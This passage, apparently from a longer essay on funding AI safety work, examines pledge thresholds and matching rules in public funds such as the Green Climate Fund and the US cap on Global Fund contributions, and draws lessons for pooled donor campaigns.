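A crash in AI shares could also cause pledges to fail. If a donor gives $5 million while solvent and then loses 80 percent of their fortune, the institute can normally keep the gift, but a donor who has only signed a pledge may be unable or unwilling to pay. Since the large AI safety funders' fortunes seem likely to fall together, several pledges to the same campaign could fail at once. Institutes therefore have good reason to prefer deposits to pledges, even from donors they trust completely.

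### The Green Climate Fund's signing threshold

The best field evidence on thresholds among small groups of funders who know one another comes from international funds financed by a few dozen governments. These governments can see one another's pledges and meet again every few years.

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries. By the end of a conference in Berlin in November 2014, governments had pledged $9.35 billion to it. They agreed that the fund couldn't commit any money to projects until they had signed agreements for at least half of that, about $4.7 billion, and set themselves a deadline of 30 April 2015. *Further contribution agreements needed for the GCF to start programming its resources* (De Marez, 2015) describes these agreements as legally binding.

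They missed it. The Green Climate Fund (2015) reported that day that they had signed for $4.0 billion, or 42.5 percent. On 21 May Japan signed for $1.5 billion, which brought the total to 58.5 percent (Green Climate Fund, *GCF reaches effectiveness, can begin allocating resources ahead of Paris Climate Conference*, 2015). The fund took about six months to reach its threshold.

Missing the deadline did little harm. The governments didn't reduce their pledges or start again. The fund waited three more weeks and still planned to approve its first projects that November. An assurance contract would have released every government from its pledge on 30 April, even though the fund was only about $700 million short and had more than $6 billion in unsigned pledges.

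No single government's signature was essential at that point. Japan could have filled the gap alone, and so could the United States, which had pledged $3 billion and signed for none of it. France and Italy could have filled it together by signing for the rest of their pledges. Each government could therefore have been waiting for the others, though there is no direct evidence of this. A Japanese official welcomed the signing as just in time for a summit of Pacific leaders that Japan was hosting that week, which suggests that the summit's date also mattered.

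Switzerland provides the clearest evidence that the threshold itself influenced what funders committed. It signed for $30 million of its $100 million pledge and said it would sign for the rest once the fund had reached its threshold. But the remaining $70 million was less than 1 percent of all pledges, and if every government had signed for only 30 percent and waited, the fund would never have reached the 50 percent threshold.

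Other signs come from when governments signed. According to the Green Climate Fund's list of agreements, New Zealand signed on 29 April, the day before the deadline. Australia and Mexico signed within seven weeks of Japan. The fund's progress may have encouraged them, but the fund also wanted every government to sign within a year of pledging, so they might have signed then anyway.

The threshold seems mainly to have reflected a bargain that governments had already struck. It was a share of what they had pledged, so it couldn't determine how much they pledged. It may have led some of them to sign sooner, and it gave the fund's director a good reason to press the rest to sign.

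A threshold of half let the fund start without the United States, which had promised almost a third of the Berlin total, but it gave the other governments no protection if the Americans didn't pay. The United States paid $1 billion before President Trump stopped further payments in 2017, long after the other governments had begun paying. A threshold of 80 percent would have protected them better, but it would also have let one legislature decide whether the fund could open.

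Two older funds have similar rules: the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects, and the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. Governments negotiate each round of contributions, and the round takes effect once they have formally committed a stated share of the total. Both funds have also accepted advance contributions that they can use before that point, so a delay does less harm. Here too, the hard bargaining over each government's share comes before the threshold applies.

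### The American cap on Global Fund contributions

The United States has used a different rule with the Global Fund. Until 25 March 2025, the U.S. Code's *Participation in the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* barred any American contribution that would raise the country's share of all contributions since 2004 above 33 percent.

This works like a matching pledge. If other donors have given *O* dollars in total, the United States can give at most

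(33/67) × *O*, or about 49 cents for each of their dollars.

The US government had to pay any money withheld under the cap to the fund as soon as other donors gave enough. After 31 July each year, it could instead spend money still withheld on its own health programmes abroad. This alternative made the cap more believable than a large donor's promise to withhold money it has no other use for. The president could suspend the cap only by determining that an international health emergency threatened national security.

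Friends of the Global Fight, an American group that campaigns for the fund, argues in *The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement* that the cap has worked very well. It credits American support with drawing $49.5 billion from other donors, and says that when the United States raised its pledge by 28 percent in 2022, Canada, Germany, Japan and the European Commission made similar increases.

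These figures don't show how much the cap achieved. Other countries had their own reasons to fight the three diseases, and some of the $49.5 billion would surely have come without the cap. The 2022 increases might have been a response to the larger American pledge, to the Covid-19 pandemic or to pressure from the fund.

Its effect on American money is easier to see. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025) puts the United States' share of the fund's money at 33 percent, exactly the limit. The country seems to have given about as much as the law allowed, so other donors' gifts probably released some American money.

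The cap lapsed in March 2025, though KFF's *An Update on PEPFAR Reauthorization* notes that Congress can restore it in spending bills and the administration can follow it voluntarily. The latest round gives a rough idea of what happens without it. In November 2025 donors pledged $12.68 billion for 2026 to 2028, including $4.6 billion (36 percent) from the United States. If the 33 percent limit had applied to this round alone, the United States could have given only about $4 billion, and other donors would have had to add almost $1.3 billion to release the rest. But the old cap counted contributions since 2004, so one round above 33 percent wouldn't necessarily have broken it.

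KFF also reports that the Trump administration hasn't paid everything the United States pledged for the previous round, although Congress approved the money and stated in its 2026 spending bill that enough was left over to fulfil the pledge. Other donors had done their part and the money was available, but the administration still hasn't paid in full.

### How governments differ from private donors

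A government minister usually can't promise money with much certainty, because a parliament has to approve it and the next government may not want to pay. That is why the Green Climate Fund needed a stage between the pledge and the payment. A private foundation can skip that stage, because its board can approve a grant, sign a deed and put the money in escrow in the same week. If the foundation breaks the deed, the institute can usually take it to court.

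Governments have stronger reasons than foundations or individual donors to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. They deal with one another on trade, defence and much else, so breaking a climate pledge can hurt them in another negotiation. They also answer to voters and journalists. Foundations deal with one another mainly over grants, and an individual donor can leave the field without explaining why. A wealthy government is also much less likely than an individual donor to lose most of its money in a year.

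The Green Climate Fund could do useful work with half its money because it pays for many separate projects. The record of such funds is therefore a better guide to a common pool for AI safety than to a campaign for one project that needs all its money at once. The organiser of a pool could copy the rule that only signed agreements count toward the opening threshold, and could also ask funders with cash to make deposits.
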